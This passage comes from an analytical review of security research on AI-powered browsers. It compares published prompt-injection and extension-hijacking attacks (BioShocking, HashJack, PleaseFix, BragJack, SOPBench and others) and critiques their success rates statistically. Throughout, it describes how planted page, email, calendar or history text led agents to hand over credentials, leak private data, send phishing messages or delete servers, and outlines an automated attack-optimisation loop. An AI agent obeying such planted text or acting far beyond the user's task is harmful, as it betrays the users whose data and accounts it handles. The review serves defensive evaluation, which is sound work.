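| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 67 of 100 | 67% | 57% to 75% |

The intervals for no successes and for three successes overlap, so three runs on each of two browsers can't establish which is safer, even if one fails every time and the other never does. Wang and colleagues tested 50 combinations of websites three times each, and combining these results gives 150 runs for each pairing of a closed browser with a model. That is enough for a useful overall rate, but not for conclusions about a particular pair of websites.

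When no attack succeeds, the rule of three is enough to estimate an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper limit of approximately 3/n. The approximation is poor for very small samples, since three attempts give a useless limit of 100%.

Saban's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found no successes in 140 attempts, which gives an upper limit of about 2.1% on the attack success rate. Saban reports 2.6%, using a stricter method that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval instead of 5% at one end. This is a good result for both models, but it does not rule out a serious risk. If the true rate were 2.1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

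These calculations all treat the attempts as independent samples of the attacks that matter. Saban wrote the attacks by hand and reused them across tasks, so the 140 attempts provide less information than 140 unrelated attacks would. The attempts also don't show how the models would respond to better attacks. Saban tried an automated search too, with up to five attempts at each combination of task and attack. It failed in all 100 attempts, but Saban does not claim that a stronger search would also fail. In a separate test of coding agents, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in as many as 40 of 40 attempts.

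### Malicious users and phishing pages

Two widely cited comparisons of AI-powered browsers did not test prompt injection. In October 2025, hCaptcha, which sells tools for detecting automated visitors to websites, tested five agents on 20 kinds of abuse. The scenarios included resetting someone else's password, trying lists of stolen card numbers and taking over a logged-in session.

In hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), the harmful request came from the user. The testers first asked in plain English, then rephrased the request if the agent refused, and finally tried simple ways around the refusal. Claude Computer Use and Manus completed all 18 scenarios that applied to them. Atlas completed 16 of 19, Comet 15 of 18 and Gemini Computer Use 14 of 16. In the final count, Comet refused twice and the others never refused. Most failures happened because the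 agent lacked a necessary feature.

Wolffarth, a manager at hCaptcha, reports in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't* (2025) that the company measured whether agents refused requests, whether they still refused after a small change in wording, and whether they completed the task. These tests check guardrails against malicious users. They matter to a shop that wants to prevent fraud, but they don't show whether a web page can make an agent act against an honest user.

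A model that refuses most malicious requests from users can still be vulnerable to attacks from web pages. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3% of malicious users' requests, but 36% of prompt injections from web pages succeeded against it. Qwen3-VL-30B, an openly available model, carried out 58% of the malicious requests, but was somewhat less vulnerable than Claude to the injections, 28% of which succeeded.

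The other comparison, by LayerX, measured how well browsers blocked phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. LayerX opened 100 recently reported phishing pages in each browser. Edge blocked 54, Chrome 47 and Dia 46, while Comet and Genspark, another AI-powered browser, blocked only seven each. LayerX repeated the test on Atlas, which blocked six of 103 pages.

These results mainly reflect whether a browser uses a list of known dangerous websites. Dia and Chrome gave the same result on 97% of the pages, and LayerX concluded that both use Google's list. The test did not require a language model to read the page or resist an instruction. LayerX also sells a browser add-on that blocks phishing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the built-in protection is weak.

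Publications often present the phishing results next to prompt injection flaws. A LayerX comparison of AI browsers lists each product's "Phishing Protection Score" beside its known vulnerabilities. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* also reports the two together. It gives the share of pages that Atlas let through as 97%, but Atlas let through 97 of 103 pages, which is 94%.

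Phishing protection can prevent some prompt injection attacks, because a browser that blocks a known malicious site also keeps its agent from reading the instructions there. But it would not have stopped Brave's first attack on Comet, because the instructions were on Reddit, which no phishing list would block.

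## Has a single attack worked on several browsers?

LayerX, the company behind the phishing comparison, used one web page with a game-like puzzle to get login details out of all six products it tried. It calls this prompt injection attack BioShocking. Three other security companies, Cato Networks, Zenity and Forever Security, have published attacks that cover several products, with less uniform results. Cato's attack failed on two of five assistants, Zenity mostly used a different attack for each product, and Forever Security's attack came through a malicious browser extension instead of a web page.

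### One page, six browsers

LayerX tested the same attack on five browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's extension, Claude in Chrome. The user opened a puzzle page and asked the agent to play the game. In the final step, the agent had to copy login details from a GitHub code repository that the user could access and hand them over to win. All six agents did so. The details were test data, but the agents reached them with the user's own access, which in a real attack could have covered an employer's private code.

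LayerX's explanation is that an agent that accepts it is playing a game treats the theft as another move. The test can't confirm this because LayerX reports no control, such as a page that asked for the same login details without a game.

Of the published demonstrations, BioShocking comes closest to showing that one attack can work unchanged on different products. LayerX describes a single page but does not say whether its wording stayed the same in every test. The tests also took place at different times. LayerX reported the Comet result to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, the day before OpenAI released Atlas, and the Claude result in January 2026.

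The attack succeeded on six browsers, but they may use fewer than six models. One company's model can drive several browsers, and LayerX does not name the models behind these six. If two of the browsers use the same model, the second success adds less evidence than a success on a different model would.

The BioShocking result is better evidence that agents fail to limit a task they have been given than that they obey any text they come across. The user told the agent to play a game whose rules were on the page, so following some of the page's instructions was part of the task, although the agents went far beyond what the user wanted. In Brave's first attack on Comet, the user wanted a summary, so the agent had no reason to follow any instruction on the page. An attacker using BioShocking would also have to persuade people to let an agent play the game for them.

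LayerX published its findings in June 2026, when Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* covered them. It gives this account of how the vendors responded:

| Product | Date of LayerX's report to the vendor | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
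| Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeats these outcomes and includes no vendor statements. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* adds that most of the six products were still vulnerable. That may be true, but LayerX gives no dates for any later tests, and a vendor that never replied could have changed its product.

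### A link that failed on two assistants

Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, described an attack called HashJack, which places the attacker's text in a part of a link's address that the browser does not send to the website. A user who follows the link arrives at a genuine page, such as their bank's. When they ask the assistant a question, the browser passes the whole address, including the attacker's text, to the model.

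HashJack "(mostly) worked" on Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, according to Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*. The same prompts failed on Claude in Chrome and Atlas. Simonovich tried six kinds of harm, including fake support numbers, false market news, wrong medicine doses and links to fake login pages.

The damage varied a good deal among those three. All of them put the attacker's false information into their answers. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often turned the link into a Google search, which made the user less likely to reach the attacker's site. Only Comet sent the attacker private data, such as the user's name, account number and transactions. It could open addresses in the background without the user clicking anything.

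Simonovich does not explain the two failures. Claude in Chrome and Atlas may not have passed that part of the address to the model, in which case text planted elsewhere might still have worked. Or their models may have received the text and ignored it, which would suggest real resistance. Either way, one failed attack is weak evidence that the next will fail. Atlas resisted HashJack at some point in the five weeks between its release and Simonovich's publication on 25 November 2025, but LayerX had already reported that BioShocking worked on it.

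The three affected companies disagreed about how serious the problem was. Google reproduced the behaviour within two days but did not treat it as a vulnerability. It closed a second report in October as intended behaviour, and the issue was still unresolved when Simonovich published. Microsoft confirmed the flaw in September and reported a fix on 27 October, adding that it had also dealt with similar variants. Bugcrowd, the company that handles Perplexity's bug reports, first closed the case because it saw no effect on security. In October, Perplexity admitted mishandling the report and the case received the highest severity rating. The final fix followed on 18 November.

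Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because Comet leaked bank details and Gemini in Chrome only gave misleading answers. But a vendor's label is still a poor guide to whether an attack works, since Google's engineers could reproduce HashJack and still conclude there was nothing to fix.

### Zenity's attacks on five products

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, calls a family of attacks on agentic browsers PleaseFix. Its research team, Zenity Labs, announced the family in March 2026 with an attack on Comet. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". At the Black Hat conference in August, Zenity presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Atlas and Copilot in Edge as well, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

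Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* divides the work into six subfamilies:

| Subfamily | Where the attack entered | Products and results |
|---|---|---|
| PerplexedBrowser | Calendar invitation | Comet: theft of local files and takeover of the user's password vault |
| PerplexedBrowser: Breaking the Patch | Not specified | Comet: access to local files again, after a fix |
| Claude-Site Scripting | Email | Claude in Chrome: theft of email, sharing of the user's whole Google Drive, takeover of Slack, X and Claude accounts |
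| GrandTheftAtlas | Comment under a post on X | Atlas: phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts, and an Amazon order sent to the attacker |
| Agent127 | Not specified | Comet and Gemini in Chrome: control of the user's computer; Edge: corruption of a database |
| HistoryFixing | False entries in the browsing history | Gemini in Chrome: deletion of cloud servers; Edge: leak of browsing history; Atlas: attacker given access to private code |

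Zenity describes the attacks as zero-click, meaning the victim only makes an ordinary request to the agent. In the Claude attack, for example, the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. HistoryFixing is a partial exception because planting the false history takes one click, although the agent can make that click instead of the user.

Four of the six subfamilies involve only one product. The other two, Agent127 and HistoryFixing, each worked on three of the five. Agent127 targets services that run on the user's own computer, such as developer tools and databases. The Agent127 attack varied between browsers: Comet's agent could open these services freely, but Chrome and Edge tried to block access, so Zenity had to get around their restrictions.

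The attacks share a mechanism that Zenity calls intent collision. The agent combines the user's request and the attacker's text into one plan, then carries out the attacker's part as though it served the user. Greshake and colleagues gave much the same explanation in 2023, as did Brave in 2025, though Zenity puts more emphasis on how the agent plans. This supports the idea of a shared cause, but it doesn't show that a page written for one product will work on the others.

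Zenity makes its broadest claim about HistoryFixing, which it calls "a class-wide technique affecting any agentic browser with history access". This is plausible, since an agent that trusts the browsing history will presumably also trust false entries in it. But three products are a small basis for a claim about every such browser, and a browser maker could make its agent trust history less.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* is some of the best evidence that attacks don't always transfer. The researchers call Atlas the most hardened agentic browser they have tested. A simple malicious page that had worked on Comet failed on Atlas, which identified it as a hacking demonstration and refused to continue. The researchers had to rework their approach before Atlas would send WhatsApp messages. They also spent a couple of days trying to make it press Amazon's final purchase button, but a hard boundary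 in its code prevented this, though the order went through by another route. An attacker could therefore have harmed Comet users with the simple page alone, but would have needed to do more work to harm Atlas users.

Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files before Zenity published the Comet attack, as Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* notes. VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* dates Zenity's report to 22 October 2025. Zenity later got past the block twice and reported the bypasses as well.

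OpenAI received the Atlas findings on 11 January 2026 and replied on 17 February. It acknowledged "meaningful risks" from prompt injection and said it was actively working on resistance to it. Anthropic classed Zenity's reports from December and January as "informative", which in bug-reporting programmes generally means that no immediate fix is needed. Both sets of flaws were still unpatched in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Zenity also reported Agent127 to Google and Microsoft, but its summary mentions no reply from either company.

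### The same weakness without prompt injection

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that one malicious extension could exploit the AI assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The attack, BragJack, works only if the victim has installed the extension (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026).

These assistants share a basic design. The model runs on the vendor's servers, and a component in the user's browser carries out its commands. That component accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. Weizman's extension took over the trusted page and used it to send its own commands. He published the Chrome case in March and then found that the same idea worked on the other four products.

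Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this technique from classic prompt injection. The attacker's commands arrive through the channel meant for the vendor, not in text planted on a web page. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages would therefore not prevent it.

The consequences again depended on the product. In Chrome, the extension could read local files, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone, but it could not control the agent. In Comet, it could control the agent, read files, take screenshots and see the browsing history. In Edge, Neon and Claude in Chrome, it could control the agent but not read local files. An extension with permission to change web pages is already dangerous, because it can often read what the user sees on them, but BragJack also gave it powers that the browser is supposed to deny it.

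Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, while the Edge flaw is rated 4.2. The findings on Comet, Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account. The company says it received a reward for each of the five, from $600 for Claude in Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, which would mean all the vendors took the reports seriously.

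BragJack is good evidence that agentic browsers can share a flaw in how they connect the model to the browser, but it doesn't show how well their models resist planted text. The headline "five AI browsers hijacked" would therefore mean something different for BragJack than for PleaseFix.

### Which products fell to which attack

The three projects that used prompt injection covered eight products between them:

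| Product | HashJack | BioShocking | PleaseFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Worked, including data theft | Worked | Worked |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| Claude in Chrome | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| Gemini in Chrome | Worked, misleading answers only | No result published | Worked |
| Copilot in Edge | Worked, misleading answers only | No result published | Worked |
| Fellou | No result published | Worked | No result published |
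| Genspark | No result published | Worked | No result published |
| Sigma | No result published | Worked | No result published |

Each of the eight products was vulnerable to at least one attack. This fills a gap in the case Brave made in October 2025, when none of the three browsers it had successfully attacked came from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI's Atlas had more protections than its rivals and was still vulnerable, so the weakness isn't limited to small companies or to products that neglected security. Trail of Bits also reported attacks on several agentic browsers but didn't name them, so its results can't be included in the table.

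The evidence that one attack can work on many products is weaker. HashJack and BioShocking worked in nine of their 11 combined results on named products, which suggests that transfer is common, at least for these two techniques. PleaseFix is evidence against this, because Zenity needed different attacks for most products, and Atlas rejected a page that had worked on Comet.

An attacker can benefit even from an attack that has to be adapted to each browser. Zenity adapted the same general idea each time, much as Weizman did with BragJack. Rewriting a page for each of the five biggest products may not be much of an obstacle to someone who wants to harm as many people as possible. It would be a bigger obstacle to an attacker who can plant only one piece of text and doesn't know which browser the victim uses.

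None of these projects reports success rates, so none shows whether attacks succeed equally often on different products.

### How many attempts does "six of six" represent?

A result of six out of six sounds like a success rate of 100%, but it may be nothing of the kind. Suppose an attack has the same probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the testers make one attempt on each of six browsers, the chance that all six succeed is

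p⁶

With p at 10%, the rate that Opera found for Brave's attack on Neon, this is one in a million. Now suppose that the testers make up to 20 attempts on each browser and count it as vulnerable if any attempt succeeds. The chance of success on all six becomes

(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁶ ≈ 0.88⁶ ≈ 46%

An attack that fails nine times out of ten can therefore easily produce a perfect score if testers try it enough times on each product. LayerX does not say how many attempts it made. BioShocking was probably very reliable if LayerX made only one attempt per product, but it might have been fairly unreliable if LayerX made many.

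Testers may also try several attacks and publish the one that works on the most browsers. If a page has an even chance of working on each of six browsers, and all the results are independent, it has a one in 64 chance of working on all six. Testers who try 45 such pages have about an even chance of finding at least one that does. There is no evidence that LayerX did this, but without a record of the pages that failed, nobody can rule it out. Selection of this kind doesn't make a successful attack any less real, but it does make nine successes out of 11 a poor estimate of how often a new attack would transfer.

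These publications rarely report failed attacks. To his credit, Simonovich reports that two products resisted HashJack, though only in one sentence. Zenity describes how Atlas resisted its first attempts, but does not say in its summary whether it tried HistoryFixing on Comet or Claude in Chrome, or what happened if it did.

All three companies that published the prompt injection attacks sell security products. LayerX offers protection for Atlas, Comet and Genspark, three of the browsers it successfully attacked, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Launches Agentic Browser Protection Solution*. Cato and Zenity promote their services alongside their findings. A weakness in every browser is better for sales than one in Comet alone, so these companies have a reason to prefer attacks that work widely and to describe them in sweeping terms.

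Vendors' responses offer some independent support, especially for HashJack. According to Simonovich, Google reproduced the attack, and Microsoft confirmed in a statement that it had fixed the reported issue. OpenAI acknowledged the general risk in its reply to Zenity. The support for BioShocking is weaker, since only LayerX reports that OpenAI fixed it and Anthropic tried to.

### Results from older versions

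These publications describe products as they were months earlier. LayerX published BioShocking eight months after reporting it to Perplexity and five months after reporting it to Anthropic. Zenity waited almost seven months after its report to OpenAI before publishing. Simonovich published HashJack nearly four months after first contacting Perplexity.

Researchers have good reason to wait until vendors have fixed a flaw, because publishing earlier could help attackers. But the products can change in the meantime. Simonovich lists the versions of the three vulnerable products, including the Gemini model that Chrome used, so readers can tell what he tested. LayerX lists no versions, so a reader in June 2026 could easily have taken the BioShocking result as a description of the current Claude extension, although LayerX had first reported it in January.

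The results for Atlas went out of date even sooner, because OpenAI shut the browser down days after Zenity presented them in the first week of August 2026. Reports that a browser resisted an attack also go out of date. Claude in Chrome withstood HashJack in 2025, but Simonovich does not say which version he tested.

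## What happens when the same attacks are run many times on different browsers?

When researchers repeat comparable attacks on several browsers, every browser leaks data, but at very different rates. The most detailed evidence comes from SOPBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026. It tests whether agents carry private data from one website to another, which the same-origin policy would prevent a script from doing. All five agentic browsers tested did. With one browser and one model, the share of runs that leaked data ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the two websites involved.

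### From a private page to a public one

In each run, the user opens a page that holds private information, such as a bank statement, and asks the agent to do something with it. The user then opens a page on another site and makes a second ordinary request, such as replying to a comment. This second page contains the attacker's text, which is meant to make the agent write the private information there. The agent doesn't need to return to the first page because the information is still in its interaction history, the record of requests, pages and replies that the model uses at each step.

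SOPBench has ten kinds of private page: shopping, banking, airline, email, calendar, messaging, human resources, document storage, insurance and pharmacy. The data can leak on five kinds of page, which imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, making 50 combinations. The attacker owns the imitation Google Form but can only post on the other four sites.

Three of the browsers are open source. VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research agents, while BrowserOS is a complete browser with an assistant in a side panel. Wang and colleagues ran each of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, o3 and GPT-5.4. They ran Comet with GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Atlas with GPT-5.5. Because GPT-5.4 ran in four browsers and Comet ran with models from three companies, it is possible to examine the effects of the browser and the model separately.

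Some of the conditions favour the attacker. The user has just handled private data with the agent and goes straight to a malicious page in the same session. The attacker's text is also where the user's request will lead the agent, for example inside the comment the user wants to answer. But a run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. The rates measure how often attacks succeed once they reach a browser in these conditions, not how often a user would meet one.

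### Forms leaked far more than comment threads

How often BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data depended heavily on the page. On forms, the agent leaked data in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page and in 81% of runs for human resources data. On the Reddit pages, the rate averaged 20%, ranging from 3% for human resources data to 42% for shopping data. The averages for X and Discord were 54% and 45%.

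The low rates on Reddit don't seem to come from an inability to carry information from one site to another, since BrowserOS completed all the harmless tasks that Wang and colleagues set it across pages from different origins.

On the forms, unlike the other pages, the attacker controls the whole page, the user has asked the agent to fill in fields, and a request for personal details looks normal. Any of these differences could explain the higher rate, and SOPBench doesn't test them separately. An agent might leak much less on a form with only one suspicious question, or much more on a Reddit page if the attacker controlled the whole page.

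Comet and Atlas followed the same pattern, leaking data in 116 of 120 runs on forms and in about 56% of runs on the other four kinds of page. But VisualWebArena with GPT-5.4 leaked data more often on Discord than on forms, in about 81% of runs compared with 65%.

The imitation pages probably did not exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, using three kinds of private data. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 61% of runs on the copied X pages, compared with 27% to 55% on the imitations. On the copied forms, it leaked data in 97% or 98% of runs.

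### GPT-5.4 in four browsers

The same model behaved quite differently in different browsers. This table gives GPT-5.4's average rate across the ten kinds of private page, for hand-written attacks:

| Browser | X | Discord | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 95% | 91% | 98% |
| VisualWebArena | 61% | 81% | About 65% |
| BrowserOS | 54% | 45% | 98% |
| Comet | 70% | 50% | 97% |

On X, the gap between SeeAct and BrowserOS is 41 percentage points, although both use the same backbone model. The attacks come from the same collection, and chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap over so many runs, so the software around the model must account for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have stronger protections, and note that BrowserOS's standing instructions include a warning about prompt injection. They did not test BrowserOS without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

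Comet's position is less certain because each of its figures comes from only 30 runs. Its 70% on X has a 95% interval of 52% to 83%, so Comet did better than SeeAct there, but its result is compatible with those of VisualWebArena and BrowserOS.

Some of the figures for the open-source browsers may also be less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues report 100 runs per combination, but for VisualWebArena with GPT-5.4, all 30 rates for X, Discord and GitHub are values that 30 runs could produce, such as 47% (14 of 30) and 83% (25 of 30). If each rate came from 100 runs, at least some would almost certainly have had other values. With 30 runs, an observed rate of 50% has an interval of 33% to 67%, compared with 40% to 60% for 100 runs. This matters most for single combinations. The averages in the table are more reliable because each covers ten combinations.

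### Three companies' models in Comet

Results from a single combination of data source and attack site are almost no evidence of which commercial browser is safer. When the private data came from a bank and the attack was on X, Comet with GPT-5.4 leaked the data in two of three runs and Atlas in one of three. The 95% Wilson intervals for the leak rates are about 21% to 94% for Comet and 6% to 79% for Atlas, so Comet could leak data on these pages far more often than Atlas, or far less often.

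Adding up all 50 combinations gives 150 runs for each pairing of browser and model, and a much clearer picture:

| Browser and model | Google Forms | Other four kinds of page | All pages | 95% interval for all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, GPT-5.4 | 29 of 30 | About 56% | About 64% | About 56% to 72% |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 53% | 61% | 53% to 69% |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 58% | 67% | 59% to 74% |
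| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 58% | 66% | 58% to 73% |

The totals are close. Switching Comet between three companies' models changed the overall rate by only about five percentage points, which chance could easily explain. But the data are also consistent with a real difference, with Claude up to about 16 points better than Gemini in Comet or up to about five points worse. Atlas used a different model from any of those in Comet, so comparing the two browsers can't separate the effect of the browser from that of the model.

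Models with similar totals can also differ on particular pages. On X, Comet leaked data in 21 of 30 runs with GPT-5.4 but 11 of 30 with Gemini. If the models were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would appear in about 2% of such comparisons. But there are 15 comparisons (three pairs of models on five kinds of page), so one gap like this is not very surprising.

The model mattered more in BrowserOS. On the Reddit pages, the average rate was about 60% with GPT-5.4-mini, 56% with o3 and 20% with GPT-5.4, the newest and most capable of the three. On X, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.4 lowered the rate in BrowserOS from 71% to 54% but raised it in SeeAct from 87% to 95%. Customers therefore can't tell whether a browser is safer than one with a smaller model just from knowing that it runs on GPT-5.4.

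One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 makes better use of BrowserOS's warning about prompt injection, while in SeeAct its greater skill mainly helps it finish the attacker's task. Testing this would require running both agents with and without the warning.

### Does the model or the software matter more?

In Wang and colleagues' results, the kind of page had the largest effect in BrowserOS and in the two commercial browsers, though they did not calculate how much of the variation came from each factor. Changing the browser while keeping the same model also had a large effect. The effect of the model ranged from almost nothing in Comet to 40 percentage points on BrowserOS's Reddit pages.

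Wu and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor changes the odds that an attack succeeds, and accounted for the same tasks appearing many times in the data. The software around the model, the model itself and the combination of the two all had significant effects. The chi-squared statistic was 331 for the software and 438 for the model, against significance thresholds of about 11 and 13. These values are very strong evidence that both matter, but they do not measure how large the effects are. The analysis also includes malicious users and deceptive page designs, so its results are not specific to prompt injection.

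The significant combined effect means that a model's advantage in one agent may shrink or disappear in another, as happened with GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS and SeeAct. It is therefore unsafe to apply a model's test result from one browser to every browser that uses the model.

Studies of other kinds of agent find that the model matters more. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports that between 40% and 49% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on which general-purpose agent software it ran in. In OpenClaw, one of those systems, replacing Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of coding agents, concludes that security depends mainly on the model and that the surrounding software only adjusts it.

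This may not apply to browsers. A coding agent usually reads project files as text, but a browser can give a model the same page as extracted text, a screenshot or a list of buttons and fields, so browser software may have more influence on what the model sees. However, the studies also used different attacks, and the Comet result that most strongly suggests a small role for the model comes from only 450 runs.

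A very effective attack can also hide differences between models. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the same open-source browser agent. Text planted in a page made the agent approve access to an account or service that the user's task never mentioned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in every run of the main experiment with both models. None of the 92 runs with a harmless page led to the unwanted request, so the planted text clearly caused the approvals. But because both models failed every time, the result can't show which would better resist a weaker attack.

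### How better attacks narrow the gaps

The large differences between pages in SOPBench come partly from differences between the hand-written attacks. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the three open-source browsers with optimised attacks. One language model wrote versions of the attacker's text, the browser ran the whole task with each version, and another model scored the results and explained why attempts failed. The best versions became the starting point for the next round.

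Optimising the attack text doubled the rate at which airline data leaked onto Reddit in SeeAct with o3, from 42% to 84%. In BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the average rate rose from 20% to 54% on Reddit, from 45% to 64% on Discord and from 54% to 69% on X, while the rate on forms was already close to its maximum. Optimisation made the most difference on the pages where hand-written attacks had worked least often, so some of BrowserOS's apparent resistance on Reddit was specific to those hand-written attacks.

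Optimising the attacks did not always help. In VisualWebArena with o3, the average rate on Discord was 95% for the hand-written attacks and 86% for the optimised ones. An automated search can miss a simple attack that a person would find, so a thorough test needs both hand-written and optimised attacks.

Comet and Atlas faced only hand-written attacks, so their overall rates of 61% to 67% may underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

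*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, October 2025), an earlier study, suggested that fixed attacks give a false sense of safety. It described a tool that tests AI-powered browsers and extensions by fuzzing, which means trying many automatically generated inputs to find ones that cause a failure. A language model generated malicious pages, and the tool opened each one in a real browser and recorded whether the assistant clicked something it should not have. The model then used the result to generate the next page.

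All the products blocked the simple attacks that Cohen started with, but by the tenth round even the best-performing ones failed in 58% to 74% of cases. Cohen also reports that attacks on page summaries succeeded 73% of the time and attacks on question answering 71% of the time, and attributes these rates to how much page content the features take in.

Cohen describes the results as preliminary, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The study's formula for the success rate of attacks by the stronger language models gives about 90% by the tenth round, well above the range for the best products. The formula may describe weaker products or an average, but the exact percentages still deserve less confidence than the general pattern. The products have also had more than a year to change, so the study is now more useful as early evidence against relying on fixed tests than as a guide to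 current browsers.

In more recent tests, Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, used newer models and many more tasks. They ran seven models on the same 1,024 tasks in a simulated environment, with up to 64 attempts at each. Unchanged attacks from real websites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. Adapted versions succeeded on 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five models. These results are for models, and a browser that uses one of them may have additional protections.

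The seven models tended to fail on the same tasks. Adapted attacks succeeded against all of them on 284 tasks (28%), compared with about 127 expected if their weaknesses had been unrelated. Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, failed on 314 tasks, and 90% of those were tasks that every other model failed too.

The overlap suggests that some combinations of page, request and attacker's goal are dangerous whichever model is used, but it isn't evidence that an attack written for one model will work on another. Chen and colleagues adapted the text to each model separately, so the seven successful attacks on a task could all have used different text.

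Success rates also depended on the attacker's goal. For Claude Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but on 8% when the attack required the agent to change something else, such as a file or a message. The figures were 81% and 29% for GPT-5.5, and 97% and 91% for Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model. How much safer one model looks than another can therefore depend on which goals the testers include.

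### Leaks without an attacker

Agents can also move private data between sites even when nobody has planted an instruction. Wang and colleagues tested this in BrowserOS by embedding a page with private information inside a page from another origin. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent included the private information in the summary in every combination they tried, with all three models. This gave the outer site information that the same-origin policy would have kept from its own scripts.

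The 100% rate depends heavily on this set-up. The user asked for a summary of everything on the page, so the agent was roughly following instructions, although the user may not have realised that the text would reach another site. Many sites with sensitive data also forbid other sites to embed their pages. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when the private and public pages were separate and they had removed the attacker's text.

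That last result is also a control for the main experiment. It shows that the planted text caused the leaks, and that the agents did not just leak private data to whatever pages they visited next.

The embedded page shows that a browser can resist every malicious instruction and still break the separation between sites. Training a model to recognise attacks would not help here, because this case involves no attack. Wang and colleagues propose checking where data came from before the agent writes it elsewhere, which would cover both cases.

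### A later test of four products

In November 2026, Zendel, Levy and colleagues reported in *Voluntary Servitude* one of the few repeated tests of several current browsers on the same page. They put a page of reviews online and asked each browser's assistant to recommend one of the listed businesses. The attacker wanted the assistant to recommend a particular fictitious company.

In one version, the planted text contained instructions, as in an ordinary prompt injection. In the other, reviews made a false safety claim about the competitors but gave the model no instructions. Each assistant tried each version 20 times:

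| Product | Planted instructions | False safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Brave's assistant | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Copilot in Edge | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Comet | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Twenty runs are enough to establish the largest differences. If all 20 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 84% to 100%, and if none do, it is 0% to 16%. Brave's assistant, which did worst, was therefore clearly more vulnerable to these instructions than Comet or the Codex browser. Twenty runs are too few to rank Comet, Edge and the Codex browser on planted instructions, because four successes in 20 give an interval of 8% to 42%, which overlaps the interval for none.

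With the false safety claim, the model draws a reasonable conclusion from false information. This is not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model follows no instruction from the attacker. Edge's assistant resisted most of the planted instructions but accepted the false claim every time, so resistance to instructions is a poor guide to whether an assistant will be misled. Brave's result is unlikely to reflect an existing preference for the fictitious company, because in separate tests without a browser, models chose the company only 0.7% of the time when nothing was planted.

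The harm was also milder than in SOPBench, since the assistants gave a bad recommendation but did not send private data to anyone. Zendel and colleagues used one page and one kind of goal, so their ranking may not hold for theft or unwanted purchases. Two of the researchers have worked at Zenity, but the company did not fund or direct the research.

Comet's results show that a single attack success rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable a product is. Comet leaked data in more than 60% of its runs in SOPBench but followed none of the 20 planted instructions on the review page. Perplexity may have improved its defences between the two tests, or the instructions on the review page may have been easier to resist. The two results can't show which explanation is right because the page, the goal and the date all differed.

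## How much do differences in browser design change the damage?

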